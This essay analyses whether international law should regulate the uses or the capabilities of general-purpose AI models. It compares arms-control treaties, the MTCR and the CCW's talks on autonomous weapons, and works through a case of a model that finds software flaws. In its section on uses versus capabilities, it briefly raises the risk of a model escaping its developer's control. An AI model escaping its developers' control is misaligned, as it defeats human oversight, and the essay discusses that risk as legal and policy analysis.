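# Regulating uses versus capabilities of general-purpose AI in international law

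## General-purpose AI and how international law restrains technology

Some rules of international law restrain technology by forbidding an act, such as the use of poison gas in war. Others forbid the technology itself, so that a state breaks the rule by making or keeping it, whatever it intends to do with it. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises this choice again because the most capable AI models now in service are general-purpose. The same model writes software, proves theorems, fills in forms and finds security flaws in computers. An international rule could forbid some uses of such a model, or it could restrict what the model is able to do. Which approach can work depends partly on how these models are built and reach their users, and partly on whom a treaty can bind.

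### How developers make and adapt a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers call the strength of each connection between units a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey to which over 100 experts contributed, describe training as repeated correction. The developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights where the network's output is wrong. The resulting skills are stored in the weights rather than written down by anyone as instructions. Although the weights are expensive to produce, they are a computer file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it.

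The longest and most expensive stage is pre-training. For a language model, the developer trains the network to predict words hidden from it in an enormous body of text. This is called "self-supervision" because the text itself supplies the answers, so people don't need to label it first. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat self-supervision as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. A bank's credit-scoring system learns only the link between an applicant's record and the chance of default, but a network that must fill gaps in arbitrary text has to build some internal representation of language and of what the text is about. That representation is then useful for tasks the network wasn't trained to do. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's guidance, similarly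 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and fits into many different products, however its maker puts it on the market.

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. For example, the American company OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

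Adapting a base model costs far less than building one. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the finished base model a little further, for instance on radiological images or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Distillation is a short cut in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000. Wang and colleagues note that someone can adapt a base model without knowing how its builder trained it, and that the builder need not know who will adapt it or for what purpose. Regulators applying a rule based on what a model was made for will therefore often get no useful answer from its builder.

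Training also does not permanently fix what a model can do. Much of the recent progress has come from letting models compute for longer before they answer, working through a problem in written steps, and from "scaffolding", extra software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer. A model with the same weights can therefore do more in one setting than in another, or more this year than last. A rule that regulates capability has to specify the setting in which a model's capability counts.

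### One model, many kinds of work

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, illustrates the breadth of a general-purpose model's abilities. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. It scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The announcement also describes it updating customer records and organising calendars.

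These are the developer's own figures, and the perfect score on attacks deserves some caution because old vulnerabilities may have been in the training data. OpenAI raised this doubt itself and built a second test using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that test, against 5.5% for the company's previous model, and found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities while taking it. The skill therefore seems real, but much less complete than a score of 100% suggests.

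The exact scores matter less for the law than the fact that one model achieved them all. Finding a flaw in a program and repairing it both require a close reading of code, so a model that is very good at repairing flaws will probably be good at finding them. With a weapon or a piece of laboratory equipment, by contrast, an inspector can at least point to the object that the rule is about.

### From model to system, and from system to user

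Most people don't use a model directly but through a system, which combines the model with whatever its provider has put around it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same distinction. It defines the model as the trained weights and the architecture (how the units are connected), and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Existing legal texts are much vaguer. Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, many of which were derived from the definition of a system.

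Courts and regulators have already dealt with the boundary between AI models and the systems built on them. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to the system rather than the underlying model, because components the developers had added elicited the obscene output. By contrast, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. It lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. As Sun and colleagues observe, however, the data may by then have become embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

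A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or through a programming interface (API) that other companies build into their products. Every request then passes through the developer, and most safeguards depend on this. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". The IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, noted in its summary of the 2026 safety report that this makes misuse harder to prevent and trace.

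A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, place filters outside the model to check its inputs and outputs, and watch for abuse after release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls combining these layers "defence-in-depth", so that if one layer fails, another may still work. The American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with outside filters that sent queries on some risky topics to a weaker model. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the redirected queries were harmless.

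Safeguards alone can change what people can do with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report, covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, "sharing identical model weights". Fable is available to the general public and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that the company has vetted. A rule on capability would treat the products as one model because their weights are identical, whereas a rule on use would treat them as two because they let customers do different things.

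### Dual-use

Anthropic describes biology and cybersecurity as "dual-use" domains. The term comes from export control, where it refers to goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. A standard example is a machine tool that can shape turbine blades or missile parts. Writers on AI tend to use the term more loosely, for anything that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, whether or not they are military.

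Cybersecurity fits both senses. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model that can find one helps defenders fix it and attackers exploit it, and at the moment of discovery both may be doing exactly the same work. OpenAI says this about its own product, and companies have had to decide which cybersecurity tasks their models will perform. The generally released version of Astra reviews and patches code but will not write a demonstration attack, even though defenders use these to confirm that a flaw is real. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code at any level of access. Anthropic concedes that its filters still block some benign requests and says it deliberately chose a wide margin.

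Treaties have managed dual-use technology before, but a general-purpose model has many more uses, most of which nobody has listed.

### Whom international law binds

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds only those that consent to it, normally by ratification. Customary international law can also bind states that have not joined a treaty, because it develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. But general-purpose AI is so new that there is little settled state practice on it.

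Companies build nearly all the leading AI models, but they are not usually parties to treaties. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) describes two ways a treaty can still bind them. It can oblige each state to pass domestic law that binds the companies and persons under its control or, less commonly, it can place duties on corporations directly. Baker argues that even with direct duties, states would probably still do most of the enforcement. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes the first approach. It requires each party to prohibit persons on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids to the state, and to enforce that prohibition through criminal law. An international rule on AI models would thus have to be agreed between states and then applied by each state to its developers, and it could fail at either stage.

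Much of what governments have agreed on AI is not legally binding. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe a first wave of initiatives that led to recommendations from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2019 and from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 2021. A second wave, from 2022, included declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and a code of conduct from the G7. Lawyers call such texts "soft law". A state that ignores one may be embarrassed but breaks no legal obligation.

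Soft law can still shape binding law. Sun and colleagues traced most of the definitions of AI in regulations and standards to OECD documents, so non-binding wording ended up in statutes, along with its ambiguities. The first binding instruments came in 2024: the EU's AI Act, and a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature that September. The latter is a framework convention, a type that Villalobos and Maas would like to see used more ambitiously. Framework conventions set out general duties and leave the detail to later agreements, called protocols, so states can start before they agree on everything. Villalobos and Maas admit that the protocols may never follow, which would leave the framework without substance.

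Arms control has a similarly structured treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states chose as the place to discuss autonomous weapons. Concluded in Geneva in 1980, it has a short general part and a set of protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Major military powers are more willing to take part in a forum where they cannot be outvoted, and any rule it adopts has their assent from the start. However, any one of them can block a rule or slow the talks to the pace of the least willing.

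### Uses or capabilities?

Baker thinks controls on particular uses are the most natural approach to deliberate misuse. States would identify the most harmful applications and prohibit them. But such controls do little about a model that malfunctions, or escapes its developer's control, while someone is using it for a permitted purpose. For those risks, he turns to controls on the development of AI systems, which would need a threshold of size or expected capability to exclude harmless systems. Wang and colleagues distrust such thresholds because the features shared by all applications of a general-purpose model are mostly technical, such as the model's size or the computing power behind it. These features are easy to measure but are poor indicators of any particular harm. They want regulators to look at use cases and their effects instead.

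Both arguments start from the fact that a single model serves an open-ended range of purposes, but they lead to different kinds of law. The question is whether an international rule on such models should prohibit certain uses or certain capabilities.

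## What a rule can attach to: use, purpose, capability or development

A rule on a technology can attach to its use, purpose, capability or development. Every legal rule has a trigger, a fact that must be true before anyone owes a duty or breaks one. A use-based rule is triggered when someone does a forbidden thing with the technology. A purpose-based rule depends on what an item's maker designed it for, or what its holder keeps it for. A capability-based rule applies because of what a system can do, whatever anyone intends. A development rule limits the making of a system, for example by capping the computing power that a developer may use for training. Rules with the same trigger can have different consequences, so a capability above some line may lead to a complete ban or only to a duty to ask for a licence.

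Suppose a general-purpose model is very good at finding flaws in software, and three parties use it to find the same flaw in a hospital's patient-record software. A security engineer at the hospital wants to repair the flaw. A criminal wants to use it to lock the records and demand a ransom. A military unit in another country keeps it on file in case of war.

### Rules on use

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is about as pure a use-based rule as treaty law contains. Its parties accept a ban on the "use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and extend it to bacteriological warfare. The full text, in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, does not mention making or keeping such weapons, so a party could stockpile gas shells and still comply. The parties also accepted the obligation only "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads this as a contract under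 which a party could respond in kind if the other side used gas first, and owed nothing to a non-party, a colony or an insurgent group. Several governments stated this in formal reservations when they joined. Most have since withdrawn them, and most lawyers now think that the ban binds every state as customary law.

The delegates had considered going further than banning use. At a conference in Washington in 1922, a sub-committee on gas concluded that research into new war gases could not be "prohibited, restricted or supervised", and that nobody could restrict the manufacture of gases with large and growing peacetime uses. It thought the only practicable limit was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation disagreed and persuaded the others to ban all use in war, in a treaty that never entered into force. At Geneva three years later, the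 Americans first proposed a ban on exports. States without a chemical industry objected that producing states would keep their gas while other states could no longer buy any. Nearly all the delegates on the military committee agreed that a ban on trade was worth little without a ban on use, and the conference eventually adopted a ban on use. A French delegate, René Viviani, had argued in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, an objection the Protocol did not address.

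The 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) prohibits an act only under certain conditions. It covers techniques that alter the Earth "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes", such as changing the weather or an ocean current. According to the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a breach requires a hostile use that causes destruction, damage or injury to another party and has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The negotiators explained these last three terms in a set of Understandings, which are part of the negotiating record and not the treaty text, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) in *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means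 serious or significant harm to human life, resources or other assets.

ENMOD allows peaceful use, and its parties promise to share information about it. A government that seeds clouds to end a drought at home complies with ENMOD, but it may well breach the treaty if it uses the same aircraft to ruin an enemy's harvest with rain. The word "hostile" makes intention part of the rule, but ENMOD is still a rule on use because intention does not breach it without an act and resulting damage.

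Under both treaties, the party in breach is a state, which normally commits the breach by its own acts. ENMOD also obliges each party to prohibit and prevent forbidden acts wherever it has jurisdiction or control, so a party can also breach it by letting others commit them. Individuals are held responsible under domestic law or, for poison gas, possibly before the International Criminal Court, whose statute borrows from the Protocol's wording. Investigators gather evidence after the event by looking for injured people and traces of the agent. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the Protocol gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for a standing mechanism to investigate alleged attacks. An ENMOD complaint goes to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. ENMOD's parties have shown little interest in reviewing the treaty. They last met to do so in 1992, and in 2013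 fewer than ten of them wanted another conference.

A rule could forbid anyone to use an AI model to break into a computer system without the owner's permission. The hospital's engineer could carry on as before because she has her employer's permission. The criminal would breach the rule when he entered the hospital's network, but not while he searched a copy of the software on his own machine. The military unit would breach nothing until it attacked. If the drafters copied ENMOD's conditions, the unit could also spy freely, because copying files destroys and injures nothing. The rule would place a needless burden on almost nobody, but it would apply too late to stop anyone's preparations.

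Violations of a ban on using AI to break into computer systems would also be hard to prove, a problem the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas did not have. A doctor can tell gas injuries from shrapnel wounds, but a break-in through a flaw that a model found may look exactly like one through a flaw that a person found. The drafters would probably do better to forbid the break-in whatever tool is used, although the result would hardly be a rule on AI.

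### Rules on purpose

A purpose-based rule lets the authorities act before harm occurs. In 1925, for example, the United States proposed banning exports of gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, conceded that someone would first have to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and the conference never did. The biological and chemical weapons conventions of 1972 and 1993 later made purpose central to their definitions.

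A person breaches a purpose-based rule as soon as they make or hold an item for the forbidden purpose. The evidence of purpose is mostly indirect, such as design documents, quantities, orders, messages and nearby equipment. If the designer's purpose counts, the item's legal status stays the same whoever owns it, but if the holder's purpose counts, the same item can be lawful for one holder and unlawful for another.

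The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among states that restrict exports of missile technology. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines three terms, listed here from strictest to loosest. Equipment is "specially designed" for use in a missile only if it has no other function or use. "Designed or modified" also covers equipment with other uses, such as a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but could move other corrosive liquids in a factory. "Capable of" depends on what the equipment can do rather than the purpose it was designed for, so any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" working in a guidance system.

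Under the strict reading, the flaw-finding model is never an attack tool, even when a criminal has a copy, because it also fills in forms and proves theorems. The looser reading helps only where a developer has modified a model for attacks. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the developer of a base model often does not know what its customers will do with it. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes an earlier problem: controls on dual-use technology start by identifying specific uses, and nobody can yet test a general-purpose model for everything it can do.

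A test of the holder's purpose separates the three parties much better. The criminal is in breach from the day he keeps the model for extortion. The military unit is also in breach unless the treaty permits national defence, which governments would very likely demand. The engineer is not in breach, although she may have to explain herself if she writes a working attack to test her repair. But the three copies of the model are identical files, so a state that wants to prove the criminal's breach has to find evidence of his purpose outside the model, in his messages and plans.

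### Rules on capability

The MTCR began in 1987 as an understanding among the G7 countries and now has 35 partners. Its strictest controls apply to complete rocket systems and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. The annex lists space launch vehicles and research rockets alongside ballistic missiles, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually carry a warhead to another country. *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that many of the small launchers then in development may resemble ballistic missiles even more closely than older launchers.

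Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, a government should start from a strong presumption of refusal when a company applies to export such systems, "regardless of their purpose". It may make rare exceptions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about the end use, but it may never approve the export of the factories that make them. The guidelines also state that they are not meant to impede national space programmes as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, but a programme with a large rocket nearly always could.

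The MTCR is a political understanding with no legally binding obligations, so no state can breach it in law. It has no verification system, and partners who doubt one another's conduct consult bilaterally. The controls become binding through domestic law. In the European Union, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) implements them in a regulation that applies directly in every member state. A company that ships a listed rocket without authorisation therefore breaks the law at the moment of export, even if its customer only wants to launch weather satellites. The evidence is engineering data, and nobody has to prove what the exporter or the customer intended.

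The MTCR is a rule on capability rather than use, even though export is an act. Shipping a rocket harms no one by itself, and governments restrain the shipment because of what the rocket could do afterwards.

Each partner in the Missile Technology Control Regime applies its numerical limits at its own discretion. In July 2020 the United States decided to exempt drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour from the presumption of refusal, which eased exports of its Predator and Reaper drones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state in charge of the policy, defended it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a responsible way to implement what he called political commitments. Others would loosen the regime further. The United States Studies Centre's *US-Australia relations and the future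 of missilery* calls the regime a particular barrier to missile and space cooperation, even between close allies.

Capability has already served as a trigger in AI regulation. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined "dual-use" foundation models partly by their potential to exploit flaws in software, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Under an equivalent of the MTCR for such models, governments would normally refuse to let a developer export any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The engineer's hospital, if it is abroad, would lose a tool that it would only have used for repairs. Every other foreign customer would bear the same needless burden, including those who wanted the model for its mathematics. The criminal will not apply for a licence, but the rule would hinder him if developers guard their weights well. Even then, he may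 manage with a weaker model that the rule does not cover, especially if the hospital has not installed last year's updates. The rule would not affect the military unit if a company in its own country built the model, because the MTCR restricts exports but not arsenals, a limitation that small states also complained about in 1925 in the case of gas.

### Three meanings of "capable"

The word "capability" covers several different facts about a model, and a rule has to specify which one it means.

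A model's capability can mean three things. The first is what the model does as released, with its filters and refusals in place. In this state, a model that finds security flaws might report them but decline to write attacks. The second is what the model could do if someone wrote better prompts, gave it tools to run code and check its results, removed the filters, or trained it further on examples of successful attacks. The weights might be the same or only slightly different, and the model might then write the attacks as well. The third is what a particular actor can do with the model. A hospital clerk with no security training may get a list of flaws that she can neither repair nor exploit. For a military unit that has programmers, money and a map of the target's network, the same list could be most of what it still needs for an attack.

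The MTCR defines a missile's "range" as the maximum distance that its design allows with full tanks and on the best trajectory, independently of any operational restriction. If a manufacturer programs a missile to fly no further than 280 kilometres, that limit does not change its range under this definition. Officials also have to consider that an operator can make a rocket fly further by reducing its payload. The MTCR guidelines separately include the capabilities and objectives of the recipient's missile and space programmes among the factors that a government weighs before it approves an export.

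The choice between these meanings changes who must do what. If the rule is about the model as released, a developer can get below the threshold by adding a filter, and a customer who removes the filter takes the model back above it. If the rule is about what the model could do, filters make no difference. If the rule is about what an actor can do, the regulator has to assess people and organisations as well as models. It is sensible to judge the hospital clerk and the military unit differently, but doing so takes a great deal of work.

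A ban on dangerous models would seem to need the middle meaning, which the MTCR uses for rockets, but a model's maximum capability is harder to define than a rocket's maximum range. A rocket's range follows from its mass, fuel and engines, and the MTCR annex specifies the weather for the calculation (a standard atmosphere and no wind). There are no such standard conditions for a model. A model's maximum also rises after release, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that tests before release can miss abilities that emerge later.

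### Rules on development

A development rule applies earlier than any other, while someone is still making the system. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 imposed one on Germany alone, forbidding it to manufacture, import or possess chemical weapons and requiring it to disclose how it had made them during the war, as Zanders recounts. After 1945 American officials proposed to place all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it saw the plan as a way to cement America's lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this history for AI. Several propose treating advanced chips somewhat like fissile material in nuclear treaties, as a scarce input through which governments can control the rest.

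Only the developer, or the state that lets the developer proceed, can breach a rule on development. The breach occurs during training, or earlier if the rule restricts the purchase of chips. The approach is attractive because chips, buildings and electricity use are physical evidence, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. But hardware is evidence only of scale. The Centre for Future Generations notes that several American universities hold between 100 and 300 of a leading AI chip for ordinary research, and it would be unreasonable to treat each of those chips as a weapon.

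If a rule on development prevents the flaw-finding model from being trained, the engineer, the criminal and the military unit all go without it, as does everyone who would have used it for something else. This rule therefore places a needless burden on more people than any of the others. If the developer finished training before the rule took effect, all three keep the model. A limit on large training runs also misses a developer who uses little compute to fine-tune an existing model for attacks.

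### Where the kinds run together

Agreements often mix triggers. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is best known for its capability line, but since 2003 it has also had a purpose-based rule. Its partners must control even unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the buyer may want them for delivering weapons of mass destruction. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of certain weapons and identifies them by their design.

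Possession with intent is harder to classify. Many criminal codes punish a person who carries an ordinary tool in order to commit a burglary. He has not yet used the tool, and it was designed for honest work, so the offence depends entirely on what he intends to do with it. The rule is therefore purpose-based, but proving the offence requires the sort of evidence about conduct that a case about use would need. If the criminal keeps the flaw-finding model together with the addresses of the hospital's servers and a draft ransom note, the addresses and the note are the main evidence of his intent, because the engineer has the model too.

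If an AI developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, only the developer possesses the model, so a rule on possession would not cover the engineer or the criminal who uses it. To restrict those users, a government would have to forbid the developer to serve certain customers or treat access to the model as a transfer of it. Either approach would turn a limit on possession into a limit on use, which the developer would have to enforce.

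A ban on use can also remove the reason for possessing an item, but only if the ban is absolute and the item has no other use. A state that can never lawfully fire a gas shell has little reason to store one. The Geneva Protocol did not go that far, because its parties could keep gas for retaliation, and many made reservations to that effect. Those reservations became pointless only when later treaties bound each party "never under any circumstances" to have such weapons. Chlorine has many other uses, so states that gave up chemical weapons kept it. Similarly, a state that promised never to attack with the flaw-finding model would still want it to protect its own hospitals, and could use it to attack if it later changed its mind.

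## Autonomy in weapons as a software function

Governments have spent more than a decade trying to write rules for a capability that lies mostly in software. The parties to the CCW held their first informal talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2014. Two years later they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party, which has met each year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the rules would bind states. The group finished in September 2026. Its text covers weapons according to what they can do, but most of its limits apply to how people use them.

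### Shared functions and invisible changes

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does rather than how it looks. A drone does not qualify if its operator makes every targeting decision by remote control. An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, since a radar and a few fixed rules can be enough.

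To attack on its own, a weapon has to find its way, recognise objects, follow one that moves, and fire. Only the firing is peculiar to weapons. A farm drone finds its own way across a field, a car with emergency braking recognises pedestrians, and a camera drone keeps a cyclist in the picture. Engineers can use much of the same software in a missile. Armies also want autonomy for tasks that hardly anyone wishes to restrict. Turkey told the GGE that the text must leave room for autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a human had authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. (The UN produces these transcripts with speech-recognition software and does not treat them as official records.)

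A sensible rule therefore has to describe a combination of functions rather than forbid each one separately. In that combination, software recognises and chooses a target and a weapon strikes it, with no person intervening between the choice and the strike.

A person's part in a drone attack may be no more than pressing a button on a screen to approve it. If a programmer removes that step, the airframe, camera, warhead and nearly all the code stay the same. An inspector comparing two such drones side by side could not see which one waits for approval. Reading the code would help, but only for the version the drone was running that day. Evidence from the battlefield is not much better because, as Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

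### The working characterisation

In September 2025 the chair's draft, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, described a combination of weapons and other technology that "can select and engage a target" without intervention by a human user. Delegations spent much of a week that month arguing over whether to add the word "identify". The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included it, describing a LAWS as a "functionally integrated" combination that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that in January 2026 the chair explained his changes to observers, including campaign groups and states outside the CCW.

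Each added verb is one more thing a system must do alone before the text covers it. If a soldier has already identified three vehicles as tanks and the weapon only chooses among them, the September wording covers the weapon, but the December wording arguably does not. The word "functionally", however, widens what the text covers. As Mexico explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the parts of a system do not have to be physically joined, so a radar, a computer and a launcher some distance apart can together make up one LAWS.

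Three qualifications followed in December. A system still fits the description if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if a particular use injures people or damages objects without killing anyone. The description also does not prevent states from changing it later or exempting certain types of system. The drafters called it a "characterisation" to avoid calling it a definition. Czechia welcomed the word because it thought the group's task was to say what it was talking about, not to settle a legal term.

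By the final session, the qualification about human operators had grown to two sentences. The first keeps a system covered if a person has only designed or programmed a set of possible targets or their characteristics. The second exempts a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine the "specific target or group of targets" themselves. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said such a group could be, for example, a particular formation that the personnel had identified. The exemption does not apply if people name only a class of targets and the system finds the members.

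### A gun, a munition and an updated drone

Many warships carry a fast-firing, radar-guided gun as a last defence against missiles. The crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, so they can switch the gun to an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires by itself. The characterisation seems to cover the gun in this mode, because the gun identifies, selects and engages targets, while the crew has chosen only a class of targets, such as fast objects heading for the ship. It makes no difference that the target is usually a missile with nobody aboard.

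Czechia asked the group not to automatically include systems such as air and missile defences and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at vehicles, all of which must react under severe time pressure. It suggested looking at what people and machines each do in a particular operation, as well as at the system's architecture. This is a reasonable way to judge whether people are in control, but it makes a weapon's legal status depend on how its crew is operating it at the time.

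A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it dives on a target. The exemption applies if an operator watches its video and picks out one truck, but not if the operator tells it to search a valley for any radar of a certain type. In an intermediate case, staff choose one radar station in the morning and the munition waits until evening to attack. By then the enemy may have moved the station, or a column of refugees may have stopped next to it.

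Ireland argued that the exemption was a loophole because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. It supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exemption to the time and circumstances of the attack. The chair added words about the moment of engagement, which he said were meant for systems that lie dormant long after people have set their targets. The addition closes part of the loophole. It also makes the exemption depend on how people planned the attack, although the text is about what a weapon can do.

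The third case is a drone that finds and tracks vehicles by itself but needs its operator's approval to fire, until a software update removes that step. Whether the update turns the drone into a LAWS depends on what "can" means in the GGE's characterisation. If it refers to the software as installed, the drone meets the characterisation only after the update, although an outsider could see no change. If it refers to what the drone could do without the approval step, the drone met the characterisation all along, as does every other armed drone with good enough recognition software. The MTCR takes the second approach to missiles when it disregards operational limits on their range. It is unclear from the GGE's characterisation which approach applies to LAWS.

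The rolling text calls for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a LAWS identifies, selects and engages targets, but the state that writes the update also carries out the review. Turkey added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Another safeguard would prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during an operation, but it would not apply when an officer orders the change.

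### "Is capable of"

India proposed replacing "can" with "designed to", which would have based the characterisation on a system's intended purpose. The updated drone's manufacturer designed it to ask for approval, so its government could have argued that the drone was still not "designed to" attack alone. Ireland called the wording another loophole, and Mexico said it would exclude a whole range of systems. Nigeria and Bulgaria preferred a technology-neutral description that focused on functions.

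Hours before the group adopted its report (listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), in den Bosch said as chair that the words "is capable of" applied to the whole characterisation, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that neither a system's design purpose nor its main function decided whether the text covered it. The group had discussed delegations' proposals for wording based on those two tests but had not adopted them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. Lawyers may consult his statement of how the group had understood the text if the wording is unclear, but it carries less weight than the wording itself.

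His statement also bears on a dispute over the word "lethal". South Korea and Australia wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force. Panama objected that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and asked whether the text would then fail to cover a weapon that severed someone's limb. New Zealand suggested that if the words were included, they should describe what the weapon could do, so that a use that killed nobody would still count. The chair put "lethal force" into his draft and later recorded that "is capable of" also applied to the manner of engagement, which comes close to New Zealand's suggestion.

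### What the text forbids

A weapon that meets the characterisation is not thereby unlawful. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibited certain uses of LAWS, and it took nearly all of these prohibitions from international humanitarian law (IHL), the existing law on how parties to an armed conflict may fight:

- States may never use LAWS that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that for some other reason nobody could use lawfully.
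- They may not use LAWS whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires in the circumstances.
- They may not direct an attack by LAWS at civilians or civilian objects.

Directing fire at civilians is illegal with any weapon, so the last prohibition adds very little. The prohibition on unpredictable effects probably matters most in practice, and whether it applies depends on the setting. A munition that searches for radars may have predictable effects over open sea and unpredictable ones over a town. The draft also asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it said states should secure by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It added that states should be able to deactivate a system in time or fit it with a self-destruct mechanism.

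Under one paragraph, which applied before any use, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not be used in compliance with IHL. They could keep or obtain such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but "only in the minimum quantity necessary", and had to destroy them afterwards. The paragraph did not cover weapons that had some lawful use, so a state could go on making a weapon that could lawfully attack a warship far from shore, however dangerous it would be in a city.

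On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of the session left, the chair removed this paragraph, by then number 34. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He said the matter might return in future negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted the lack of any mention of the transfer and diversion of such weapons. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Cuba said that the paragraph had majority support, and New Zealand thought there had still been ways to keep its substance. The Philippines also regretted the deletion but accepted the chair's reasons.

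The word "shall" was a real difficulty, but delegations that disliked it may well have also disliked the new duty that came with it. Turkey's closing statement lists at least six paragraphs that still said "must", which Turkey accepted on the understanding that they restated obligations each state already had. A ban on manufacture is harder to read that way, because IHL is mainly about conduct in war.

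Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that further cuts before the adoption removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final version also referred only to IHL, whereas earlier drafts had referred to international law in general. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Some duties that apply before a weapon is used remained. The chair's later summary mentions measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and Turkey's statement refers to legal reviews.

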